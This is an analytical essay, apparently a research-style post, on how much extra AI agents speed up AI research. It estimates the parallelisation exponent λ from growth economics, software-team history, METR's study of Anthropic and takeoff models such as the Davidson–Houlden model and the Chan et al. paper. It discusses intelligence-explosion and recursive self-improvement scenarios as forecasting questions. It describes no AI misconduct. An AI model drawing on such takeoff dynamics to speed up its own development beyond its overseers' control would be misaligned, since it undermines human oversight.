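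Naam also quotes OpenAI data showing 124 times as many tokens per researcher and 1.6 times as many experiments. Neither figure appears in OpenAI's written account, so they probably come from its charts. The account does say that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. It also says that OpenAI's computing power has grown significantly since 2025, and this growth, rather than agents, could explain some of the increase.

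Estimates of how much AI use has grown depend heavily on the starting month. The programmer Simon Willison describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily AI spending is close to zero in February, about $50 in April and roughly $600 in late August. That is about a 12-fold rise from April and a far larger one from February.

The number of experiments is also a poor measure of how fast any one project moves. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips and made up about 85 per cent of the drop. The laboratory stayed almost as busy even though one of its most important projects had slowed down.

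OpenAI's agents still need a lot of human attention. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Naam reports that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what they wrote.

According to Naam, AI models at Anthropic collaborate on or lead more than 90 per cent of research and development tasks, but the company reports no case of a model completing one alone. Every project therefore still takes some of a person's time, so Anthropic can't multiply its projects simply by running more agents.

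Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers.

The argument depends on what researchers do with extra code. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, she could at most double her output, and she would need only twice as much code. If she produces eight times as much useful code, she must have found projects that need more code and less other work. In Kwa's economic models, such a shift implies a more than twofold gain.

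Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and says that others at METR disagree with him. One reader replied that agents let their team test more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before. Code output can therefore rise eightfold while useful results rise much less.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR has since tried to measure the results directly. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic. The team reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, records of the computing power used for training, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

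METR found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The pace rose by 90 per cent, and 80 per cent of that is about 70 percentage points, so AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is only just compatible with Anthropic's earlier statement that AI hadn't yet produced a sustained doubling.

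Outsiders can't fully check the attribution to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

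The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. Lorica reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI may improve faster than on messier work.

The result also relies on unreleased models. They make it much less plausible that progress jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos model and had no lasting change in pace, though the blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see it that way. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be the most informative part about parallel work.

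METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model gave much higher estimates than METR's. In informal polls and interviews, they said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may be overestimating, as people often do when a tool makes work feel easy, or they may be right about their own tasks while waits for chips, training runs or decisions still slow the laboratory as a whole.

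### Why these figures don't give λ

If 124 times as many tokens produced 1.6 times as many experiments, the exponent in the formula for λ would be ln 1.6 / ln 124, or 0.10. Naam uses this kind of gap in his argument against a rapid takeoff.

But the answer depends on whether agents count as workers. OpenAI had 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, or 4.1 days in total. If hardly any agents were working at the start, and an hour of agent work counts the same as an hour of human work, labour grew about fourfold. The exponent would then be ln 1.6 / ln 4.1, or 0.33. Neither number measures λ itself, because both are based on the number of experiments, which can rise without any increase in useful discoveries.

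Even a perfect measure of progress would leave a harder problem, because companies change many things at the same time as they add agents. Suppose a laboratory runs ten times as many agents as last year and makes progress twice as fast. The right value of λ depends on what else happened:

| What else happened | Effect of ten times as many agents | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 times as fast | 0.30 |
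| A better model alone made progress 1.5 times as fast | 1.33 times | 0.12 |
| More chips alone made progress 1.8 times as fast | 1.11 times | 0.05 |
| Human review halved a fourfold gain | 4 times without that delay | 0.60 |

Better models and more chips make the estimate of λ too high, because the simple calculation credits agents with gains they didn't cause. Slow human review makes the estimate too low if we want to know how a fully automated laboratory would perform. Without knowing the size of these effects, we can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low overall.

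METR's estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration doesn't solve this, because it combines the benefit of more agents with the benefit of smarter ones, and only the first is relevant to λ. Training compute is also only part of the computing power a laboratory uses, because researchers need chips for experiments too.

A laboratory could measure λ on its own work by randomly assigning 4, 16 or 64 agents to each of a set of similar projects. Every project would use the same model and have the same access to human reviewers. Half the projects could each have the same number of chips regardless of how many agents they had, while the other half got more chips with more agents. Comparing the two halves would separate the effect of extra agents from the effect of extra computing power. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published results from a test like this.

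## What do human research teams suggest?

Nobody has published a controlled measurement of λ for a large AI laboratory, so forecasters have mostly borrowed values for human research from growth economics and, less directly, from software projects. These values range from about 0.1 to 0.85, and most describe whole economies rather than teams.

### What the exponent stood for

Around 1990, many growth models implied that an economy with more researchers would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. American income per person rose by 1.75 per cent a year between 1870 and 1929 and only slightly faster, by 1.95 per cent a year, between 1950 and 1994, although far more people worked in research in the later period (Jones 2002, *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*).

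In Jones's equation, growth still comes from research, but extra researchers achieve less if ideas get harder to find (β above zero) or if there is a stepping-on-toes effect (λ below 1).

In this kind of model, λ describes the whole economy rather than any one laboratory. Jones and Williams assume that a single firm is too small to affect the productivity of research, so a firm that doubles its research doubles its discoveries. When the whole economy doubles its research, discoveries less than double. The model leaves out meetings, waiting and conflicting edits inside a team.

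AI forecasters use λ more broadly than Jones and Williams, who used it to describe duplicated research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, explain it with the old joke that nine women can't make a baby in a month, which is about work that must be done in sequence. A laboratory whose AI copies share everything they learn could avoid much of the loss from duplication, but would still face other losses, such as delays from sequential work.

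Duplication is sometimes worthwhile. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), written for the US Air Force, uses a mathematical model to work out when to pay for several competing projects with the same aim. The case for doing so was clearest when the technical advance was large and the projects were still at an early, cheap stage. If three designs each have an independent 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 87.5 per cent. Two of the three teams may prove unnecessary, but nobody can know in advance which two.

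### Estimates from spending and patents

Jones and Williams estimate λ from the return on research spending. In their model,

λ = return on research × research share of output / productivity growth

They take 30 per cent a year as a cautious figure for the return, based on earlier studies that compared industries. American companies spent an average of 2.2 per cent of private business output on research between 1957 and 1997, and productivity grew by 1.25 per cent a year between 1948 and 1997. These figures give 0.30 × 0.022 / 0.0125, or 0.53, which they round to 0.5 and treat as a lower bound.

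The bound depends on the estimated return of 30 per cent. If the true return were 15 per cent, the bound would be 0.26. Jones and Williams accept that estimates of the return can be biased. They run their model with values of λ across the whole range from zero to one and don't commit to any of them.

Other economists have estimated the exponent directly, by comparing research input with some measure of new ideas. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists a number of these studies, including the following:

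| Approach | Countries | Published | Exponent on research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent counts | United States | 1992 and 1993 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| Models with different kinds of knowledge spillover | OECD members | 2000 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| A modified growth model | United States and Germany | 2004 | 0.10 to 0.48 |
| Long-run statistical relationships | International | 2006 | 0.21 |

The OECD estimates all come from one study, whose results changed with its assumptions about how knowledge spreads between countries. A thousand times as many researchers would make progress four times as fast with an exponent of 0.20, and about 355 times as fast with an exponent of 0.85.

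The patent estimates come from the economist Samuel Kortum. Jones and Williams doubt that his value of about 0.2 applies to their model, partly because the number of patents showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. If research grew while patents stayed flat, counting patents will suggest that the extra research achieved very little. But patents may have become more valuable on average, or companies may have changed how often they applied for them.

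Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates statistically and found an average of about 0.2. This is the broadest evidence available, but the individual estimates vary widely, and Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias. The estimates were higher in studies that measured research input by labour, the measure closest to a count of AI agents.

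AI forecasters sometimes connect the value of 0.2 with Tamay Besiroglu, who has studied the returns to research at the organisation Epoch AI. The connection is second-hand. Tom Davidson wrote in an online discussion that he thought Besiroglu saw some evidence for values that low, but he didn't cite a study. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that problems with the methods can make such estimates highly uncertain or unreliable.

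### Why history doesn't settle the value

The main problem is that the number of researchers and the difficulty of finding ideas have grown together. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density has doubled at a fairly steady pace throughout. The extra researchers must therefore have just about offset the extra difficulty, but how much difficulty that was depends on λ:

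| λ | How much 18 times as many researchers add | Implied rise in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 times | 18 times |
| 0.5 | 4.2 times | 4.2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |

All three rows fit the record equally well. When research input and technology both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, which equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input. A high λ with rapidly growing difficulty therefore fits the data as well as a low λ with slowly growing difficulty.

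A sudden jump in the number of researchers would separate the effect of λ from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. If the number of chip researchers doubled overnight, the pace of progress would change by a factor of 2^λ before ideas had time to become harder. But research workforces usually grow slowly. When they grow quickly, it's often because the field has become promising, and then some of the faster progress would have happened anyway, so ignoring this would lead to an overestimate of λ.

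Poor records have the opposite effect. If random error accounts for a third of the variation in recorded research input, a simple regression will give an estimate of 0.4 when the true λ is 0.6, because the false differences in input produce no differences in ideas. This may be why Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that used instrumental variables, a statistical method that can correct for such errors.

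Researchers also differ in ability. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that the number of people working on the abilities of language models has roughly tripled each year. He thinks their average ability has fallen, so the workforce adjusted for ability has only doubled each year. If λ is 0.7 for researchers of equal ability, doubling the adjusted workforce makes research about 1.6 times as fast. An economist who measured the workforce by headcount alone would estimate λ as 0.7 × ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.44.

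The error could also go the other way. Jones studied a period in which Americans were spending more years in education. If researchers became better trained as they became more numerous, a headcount would understate the growth in research input, and λ would look higher than it was.

### Late software projects

A software team resembles a team of coding agents more closely than a national economy does. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, made the best-known claim about software teams. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because newcomers have to learn the system from the people already building it, everyone has to communicate with more colleagues, and some work can't be divided.

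Brooks was writing from experience and called his rule an outrageous oversimplification, but it holds in some cases. Suppose five people have four weeks of work left, and five more join them. For the first three weeks, the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of one experienced person's time. The team completes 7.5 of the 20 person-weeks in that time, and all ten people then finish the rest in another week and a quarter. The project takes four and a quarter weeks instead of four.

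If the same team had 20 weeks of work left, the newcomers would cut the time to about 12 weeks. Doubling the team would then speed up the work by a factor of 1.6, which corresponds to a λ of 0.71. So Brooks's law is mostly a warning about hiring close to a deadline, and it doesn't imply that large teams are always slow. If the newcomers needed no training and the work could be divided, ten people would halve the time in both cases.

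In 1978, Lawrence Putnam published a formula for software projects in which effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3) is constant for a program of a given size. Halving the time therefore takes 16 times the effort. Since the team has to fit this effort into half the time, it must be 32 times as large, which gives an exponent λ of ln 2 / ln 32, or 0.2. Other software researchers have disputed that the trade-off is so steep.

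Forecasters also use higher values. At least one participant in the debate over AI takeoff chose 0.4 as about the harshest penalty they had heard of. They believed it came from studies of software engineering but did not name any.

### A thousand researchers or one fast one

Davidson and Greenblatt discussed which value suits AI research. Greenblatt had used 0.7, from an earlier takeoff model by Davidson. Davidson replied that his median was now about 0.4, but that there was little evidence to estimate it precisely.

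Greenblatt objected that a thousand researchers of average skill at OpenAI would then achieve only as much as one of them working at 16 times normal speed. He found this implausible, and thought 0.2 was even worse. The table shows what several values imply:

| λ | 1,000 researchers equal one working at | 1,000 researchers equal 100 working at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 times normal speed | 1.6 times normal speed |
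| 0.4 | 16 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.55 | 45 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.7 | 126 times | 5 times |

A person at 16 times normal speed does 16 years of work in a year. Greenblatt's objection therefore comes down to whether one average employee, working alone for 16 years, could do what a thousand do in one. The lone employee would have no meetings and would never repeat a colleague's experiment. But they would have to write the code for the chips, prepare the data, design the experiments and find every mistake in their own work. Someone unusually gifted might get surprisingly far, but an average employee seems unlikely to match the output of the thousand.

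This is a good argument against a λ of 0.4 that holds all the way from one researcher to a thousand, but a much weaker one against a λ of 0.4 for a laboratory that is already large. Suppose λ is 0.8 between one researcher and ten, 0.6 between ten and a hundred, and 0.4 between a hundred and a thousand. A thousand researchers then equal one researcher working at 63 times normal speed, even though λ in the last step is the 0.4 that Davidson proposed. λ often falls like this as a team grows, because teams make the easiest divisions of labour first.

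Greenblatt made this distinction himself. He thought it quite reasonable that a thousand researchers might match a hundred working at 2.5 times normal speed. For changes near a laboratory's likely size, his median estimate was about 0.55, though he also thought 0.4 was plausible.

Greenblatt also suspected that he and Davidson meant different things by λ. He was comparing more researchers with faster researchers, while Davidson might have been including the shortage of chips for experiments. A calculation by Davidson and Houlden shows how much this matters. They estimate that, with the number of chips fixed, having 30 times as many researchers would make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while making the existing researchers think 30 times as fast would make progress 5.5 times as fast.

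Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.3. But researchers who think 30 times as fast don't speed up progress 30-fold either, because they have to share the same chips. Having 30 times as many researchers is equivalent to having the original ones think about 7.7 times as fast, which gives an exponent of 0.6. If Davidson's 0.4 included the same chip shortage, the exponent in Greenblatt's sense would be 0.8, and a thousand researchers would be equivalent to one working at about 250 times normal speed. His objection would then no longer apply.

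The falling quality of recruits could also explain part of the gap. Under Greenblatt's guesses about the workforce, a λ of 0.7 for equally able researchers becomes 0.44 when researchers are simply counted, so estimates of 0.7 and 0.4 may both fit the same laboratories.

The exchange produced no new data. Davidson and Houlden later settled on 0.6 but noted that they knew of no good evidence for that value.

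### From people to copies

Several causes of a low λ in human teams would largely disappear with AI. For example, a laboratory's thousandth hire may be less able than its first, but copies of a model are equally able. Forecasters who apply a human λ to copies should therefore prefer one that adjusts for differences in ability, which in the example above would be 0.7 rather than 0.44.

AI copies also need much less training. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same knowledge and working notes, and can share code and experiment logs, without years of education. The delay in the Brooks example would almost disappear. Trammell thinks the move from human to automated research could bring a large one-time improvement in how well researchers work in parallel.

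This advantage could be greatest in fields where people have the most to learn. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* reports that the average numbers of authors and citations per AI paper rose as the field grew between 1983 and 2023. One possible explanation is that no one can now master everything a project needs, so people specialise and have to explain their work to each other. If an AI system already has all that knowledge, its copies can avoid some of this specialisation and explanation. The figures are indirect evidence, since teams may also have grown because projects became larger.

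Automated researchers would also be less likely to leave and found a rival company. Trammell mentions this as a separate way automation could speed up progress, but it would also reduce duplication, because fewer rivals would be repeating each other's work in secret. Davidson and Houlden add that people have to coordinate through language, which is slow and imprecise, while AI copies might exchange their internal numerical representations directly. They guess that better coordination could make a large group of AI systems three to ten times as effective, but they offer no measurement.

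The main reason to expect a lower λ is that copies have the same blind spots. If one copy dismisses an idea, the others probably will too. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than two physicists who thought as differently as Einstein and Niels Bohr.

When agents compete to find the best result, similarity between them reduces the benefit of running more attempts. In the earlier best-of-N example, single attempts averaged 50 points with a spread of 10, and the best of 100 independent attempts averaged about 75. If the attempts have a correlation of 0.75, because the agents tend to make the same good and bad choices, the gain over the average is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), or one half. The best of the 100 attempts then averages about 63, roughly the same as the best of six independent attempts.

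Trammell calls the current lack of variety among AI copies a severe limitation, but doesn't think it has to last. Developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a human brain, so they could train copies differently or let them learn from different experiences. The copies would then lose some of the advantage of starting with the same knowledge, and might have to spend more time explaining themselves to each other.

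Agents don't yet seem to have much of an overall advantage over human teams. Ord thinks his range of 0.5 to 0.7 for agent teams is similar to economists' estimates for human teams, but many published estimates for whole economies are lower. Agents that organised themselves in programming tests overwrote each other's files, even though none of them needed training. Identical knowledge evidently doesn't produce good coordination by itself. Better tools could prevent many of these conflicts, though, so current teams may be a poor guide to later ones.

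Human evidence also covers only a limited range of group sizes. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that applying Jones's model far outside the conditions economists have observed is likely to mislead. The 18-fold rise in chip researchers took decades, while an automated laboratory might increase its research workforce a thousandfold much faster. Even a precise estimate of λ from the history of chips would be weak evidence about the effect of such a large increase.

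## What do takeoff models assume, and do the measurements agree?

Anyone who forecasts AI takeoff has to assume how much a sudden, large increase in researchers would achieve. In the main models, the exponent on research labour ranges from about 0.3 to 1.4. Ramez Naam thinks such assumptions are far too generous, because experiments with teams of agents show gains diminishing much faster. Tom Davidson wrote or co-wrote four of the five main models, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

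### How the models count labour

Most models start from Jones's equation, in which the pace of progress rises with the number of researchers to the power λ. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord writes the link to AI as

research labour = computing power × software efficiency

If better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, research labour doubles. Ord notes that this is an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since each researcher stays as clever as before. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because a laboratory could also make its AI smarter.

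The exponent of 0.7 that Greenblatt used comes from the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson describes in his *Takeoff speeds report*. The model covers both the approach to full automation and what follows, and includes hardware research and rising investment. Its main measure of takeoff speed is the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. One possible endpoint he suggests is the year in which the world could run 10 billion AI systems that each match a human at cognitive work. He assumes that even unlimited cognitive labour would raise economic output only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stayed fixed, which is a much harsher limit than he assumes for research.

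In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson instead compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. They estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. If the number of researchers doubled every nine months, efficiency would double 1.5 times for each doubling of researchers, so r, the returns to software research, would be 1.5. The comparison doesn't need a separate λ, because the historical record already includes any losses from researchers duplicating each other's work. But the workforce grew gradually, and a sudden jump could cause larger losses. Naam says that Eth and Davidson illustrate their model with a case in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, which corresponds to a λ of 1.

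Davidson and Houlden separate labour from the chips that researchers need for experiments:

research input = labour^α × chips^(1−α)

pace of progress, at a given level of software = constant × (research input)^λ

They set α at 0.5, so that labour and chips matter equally, and λ at 0.6. If labour and chips both double, progress becomes 2^0.6 (about 1.5) times as fast. If only the number of researchers doubles, the exponent is α × λ = 0.3 and progress becomes about 1.2 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden call this product p and let it vary from 0.15 to 0.6. With α at 0.5, p can reach 0.6 only if λ is 1.2.

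They consider p less important than their other parameters, because r determines whether progress accelerates and p only affects how quickly. In their model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With their median r of 1.2, each doubling is about 3 per cent shorter than the last if p is 0.3, and 7 per cent shorter if p is 0.6. Their simulations draw p and r independently, although a lower λ would reduce both.

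This formula predicts that software progress would become 15 times as fast in the first jump, when AI replaces each human researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden also considered surveys of AI researchers and other estimates, and settled on a median speedup of 8 times, with a range of 2 to 32. Thirty copies at 30 times the speed provide 900 times the labour, so the median corresponds to an exponent of 0.31 on total labour, and the range to exponents of 0.10 to 0.51.

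The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used another method for its scenario *AI 2027*. According to Davidson and Houlden, it relied less on returns to research and more on estimates of how long people would take to build superhuman AI without AI's help. It also listed ways plentiful AI labour would save time, such as running smaller experiments and wasting less computing power. From these, it estimated that a superhuman coder would make progress 5 times as fast, and a superhuman researcher 417 times as fast. If the coders are as numerous and fast as the AI researchers in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, the first figure implies an exponent of about 0.24. The superhuman researchers match the best humans, so the second figure reflects greater ability as well as greater numbers and can't be converted to an exponent in the same way.

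*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) limits λ, which it calls a potential parallelisation penalty, to at most 1. It also leaves open how well labour can replace chips. If labour can't replace chips at all, a million extra agents achieve nothing once the chips are fully in use, even if λ is 1.

### Where an exponent of 1.4 comes from

The highest value comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Davidson and Eth themselves. Naam writes that in their model, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. He is right. The supplement to the paper gives the equation

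dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of software and E is effective research labour, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Doubling E multiplies the pace by 2^1.4, which is 2.6.

Both values come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and are averages across three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues don't explain why λ is above 1. This seems to conflict with their main text, which lists duplicated effort and the difficulty of dividing up valuable research as two of the things that hold progress back.

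A λ above 1 could be real, because a larger field lets people specialise and combine more of each other's findings. Four of Meta's research agents reached a given score in about an eighth of the time one took. But estimates from historical data can also exceed 1 when the true λ is well below 1.

Suppose the true λ is 0.6 and progress also rises with computing power, with an exponent of 0.4. If the number of researchers doubles while their computing power quadruples, progress becomes about 2.6 times as fast (2^0.6 × 4^0.4). An economist who credits the whole gain to the researchers will calculate a λ of 1.4. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that computing power and research grew together, and that this could make estimates of r too high.

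Miscounting researchers can have the same effect. The underlying estimates use the number of people who published papers in a subfield as a stand-in for research labour. If many useful ideas came from neighbouring fields that were growing faster, the actual research workforce may have quadrupled while the count of authors doubled. A true λ of 0.7 would then look like 1.4.

Halving both λ and β would fit a steady trend equally well, as with the history of computer chips. It would also leave r at about 1.4, so the paper's main conclusion, that r is probably above 1, doesn't depend on λ being 1.4. The paper's estimate that progress could become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years does depend on it, because λ − β, which governs the acceleration, would fall from 0.39 to about 0.2.

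The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour if each exponent and the level of software stayed constant. The last row gives Ord's range for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents.

| Source | Exponent | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, implied by its estimate for coders | 0.24 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 9 |
| Davidson and Houlden, fixed chips | 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16 |
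| Davidson and Houlden, chips grow with labour | 0.6 | 4.0 | 16 | 250 |
| *Takeoff speeds report* | 0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 630 |
| Forethought, illustration | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.4 | 25 | 630 | 400,000 |
| Agent teams, Ord's range | 0.5 to 0.7 | 3.2 to 5.0 | 10 to 25 | 100 to 630 |

An increase of 10,000 times is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If an AI system needs 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work, those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, 10,000 times as many as in a laboratory with 2,000 human researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and assume that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents each produced about 1.2 million tokens in eight hours. If that counts as a day's work, the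 chips could do the work of about 8 million researchers.

With an exponent of 1.4, that laboratory would make a year's progress every 80 seconds. Chan and colleagues don't claim this, since their calculation starts from today's pace of software progress and leaves out the initial jump in labour. They also warn, citing Trammell, that such equations may fail for extremely large amounts of labour.

### Naam's case against the models

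Naam ranks the possible returns to extra agents from accelerating to flat. Logarithmic returns, where every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, rank below power laws. Below logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the gains may stop altogether. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to one of the last two patterns. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 fit this view, since most of the gain came from the first ten agents. The fall in scores that Wang and colleagues saw between teams of 64 and 100 also fits.

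Naam plots the gains from experiments next to those the models assume, first for up to 100 agents and then for up to a billion. By a billion, the models' gains are larger by orders of magnitude. The arithmetic behind such a gap is simple. Take a power law with an exponent of 0.6, and a logarithmic law that gives the same gain from the first doubling:

| Agents | Power law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|
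| 10 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 16 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 7.9 |
| 1 billion | 250,000 | 16 |

Under the logarithmic law, a billion agents achieve about as much as a hundred do under the power law.

Naam argues that logarithmic returns are too weak to keep a feedback loop going if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. If that increase is 20 per cent, then after 20 doublings the next one takes 38 times as much research as the first, and the laboratory can run about a million times as many AI researchers as it could at the start. Under the logarithmic law in the table, they would work about 11 times as fast as the original group, so progress would have slowed to less than a third of its original pace. Under the power law, they would work about 4,000 times as fast, and progress would have sped up to about 100 times its original pace.

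Naam forecasts that without breakthroughs in how well agents work in parallel, even billions of copies of today's models are unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He expects AI to need such conceptual breakthroughs before self-improvement can sustain itself. In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He describes the evidence on agents as thin, expects to revise his view as more arrives, and treats newly released data from Anthropic as a natural experiment that could test it.

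Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published both essays, comments on them in his introductions. He doesn't dispute Naam's reading of the experiments and finds the argument about agents interesting, but he isn't sure how much it matters in practice, because the underlying models are improving at an impressive rate with or without teams. He calls himself agnostic about the earlier essay.

### A score can flatten while the speed-up continues

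Putting the two kinds of curve on one chart is a problem because the models' exponents describe how fast research progresses, while most experiments with agents report test scores. A score can level off near a ceiling while extra agents keep saving time, as the Opus 5.5 results suggested.

Imagine a test on which a particular model can never score more than 80 points. Suppose its score is 80 × W/(W + 5), where W is the hours worked multiplied by the team's speed-up, and suppose λ is exactly 0.6 for teams of every size:

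| Agents | Speed-up | Score after 2 hours | Score after 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23 | 64 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 49 | 75 |
| 100 | 16 | 69 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 77 | 80 |

After two hours, the three tenfold increases add 26, 20 and 8 points in turn. These returns fall in Naam's weakest category, but the thousand agents still work 63 times as fast as one.

Scores that rise logarithmically with the number of agents are no better as evidence against the takeoff models. Scores often follow roughly the same curve when a single AI model gets more time to think. If that curve proved that extra agents were almost useless for research, it would also prove that extra time was almost useless, and ten years of research would be worth little more than one.

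None of this shows that the models' exponents are right. If λ in the imaginary test fell from 0.6 to 0.3 beyond ten agents, a hundred agents would work only half as fast as the models assume. Yet they would score 78 after 20 hours instead of 79, a difference no real experiment would detect.

A narrower form of Naam's argument also holds. In the example, no number of agents can score above 80 points, because the model's own ability sets the ceiling. If today's models can't make the discoveries that would improve AI, adding copies won't produce them sooner. In the experiments, small teams solved some problems that single agents never did, which suggests that the ceiling isn't completely fixed, but this was tested on only a few tasks.

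### More researchers, or better ones

Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* argues that speed can turn into ability, at least in AI research. Agents that run experiments on how to improve AI don't become smarter themselves, but their work makes the next model smarter. An experiment that adds copies of one model can't capture this, because the model changes in the feedback loop.

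The takeoff models try to account for the quality of researchers by treating a better model as a larger workforce. Davidson and Houlden say software has doubled once when an improvement speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. They estimate that training a model with twice the effective computing power is worth about two such doublings, or four times as many copies. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Because the models convert quality into copies, "100 times the labour" in them can mean a smaller number of better researchers, while in the experiments it always means 100 copies.

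Naam and Chan et al. both doubt that large numbers of weak researchers can substitute for better ones, but they draw opposite conclusions. Naam infers that running more copies won't lead to runaway progress. Chan et al. write that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. They conclude that a gain in ability could be worth more than their model assumes, which would make r higher and an intelligence explosion more likely.

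Both inferences are reasonable, and they conflict only if the next gain in ability depends on the copies. If laboratories can find better models through many modest experiments, then weak returns to copies on hard problems do little to stop the loop. If better models need ideas that current ones can't produce, Naam is right that more copies won't help. The successive NanoGPT records are some evidence for modest steps, since the average record saved only about 4 per cent, but they are weak evidence about research on frontier models.

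### How close the numbers are

Ord's range of 0.5 to 0.7 is the most direct estimate for agents. It includes Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 and, at its upper end, the Full Takeoff Model's 0.7, so it is consistent with the middle of the range of assumptions. It conflicts with Chan and colleagues' 1.4, which is twice Ord's upper value.

The agreement is weaker than it looks because Ord's range describes single tasks, while the models concern the pace of a whole field. A team on a cybersecurity task also has little need to compete for chips, so its speed-up is closest to the case where chips grow along with labour. Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3 is the relevant assumption for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, but no published experiment has measured that exponent for AI research.

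Understanding AI suggests that teams might do better at research than Ord's range implies. Much of AI research consists of long tasks with checkable progress, and teams helped most on such tasks in the Microsoft and Berkeley study. But checking progress on a frontier model often takes a lot of computing power, so the shortage of chips is again a constraint.

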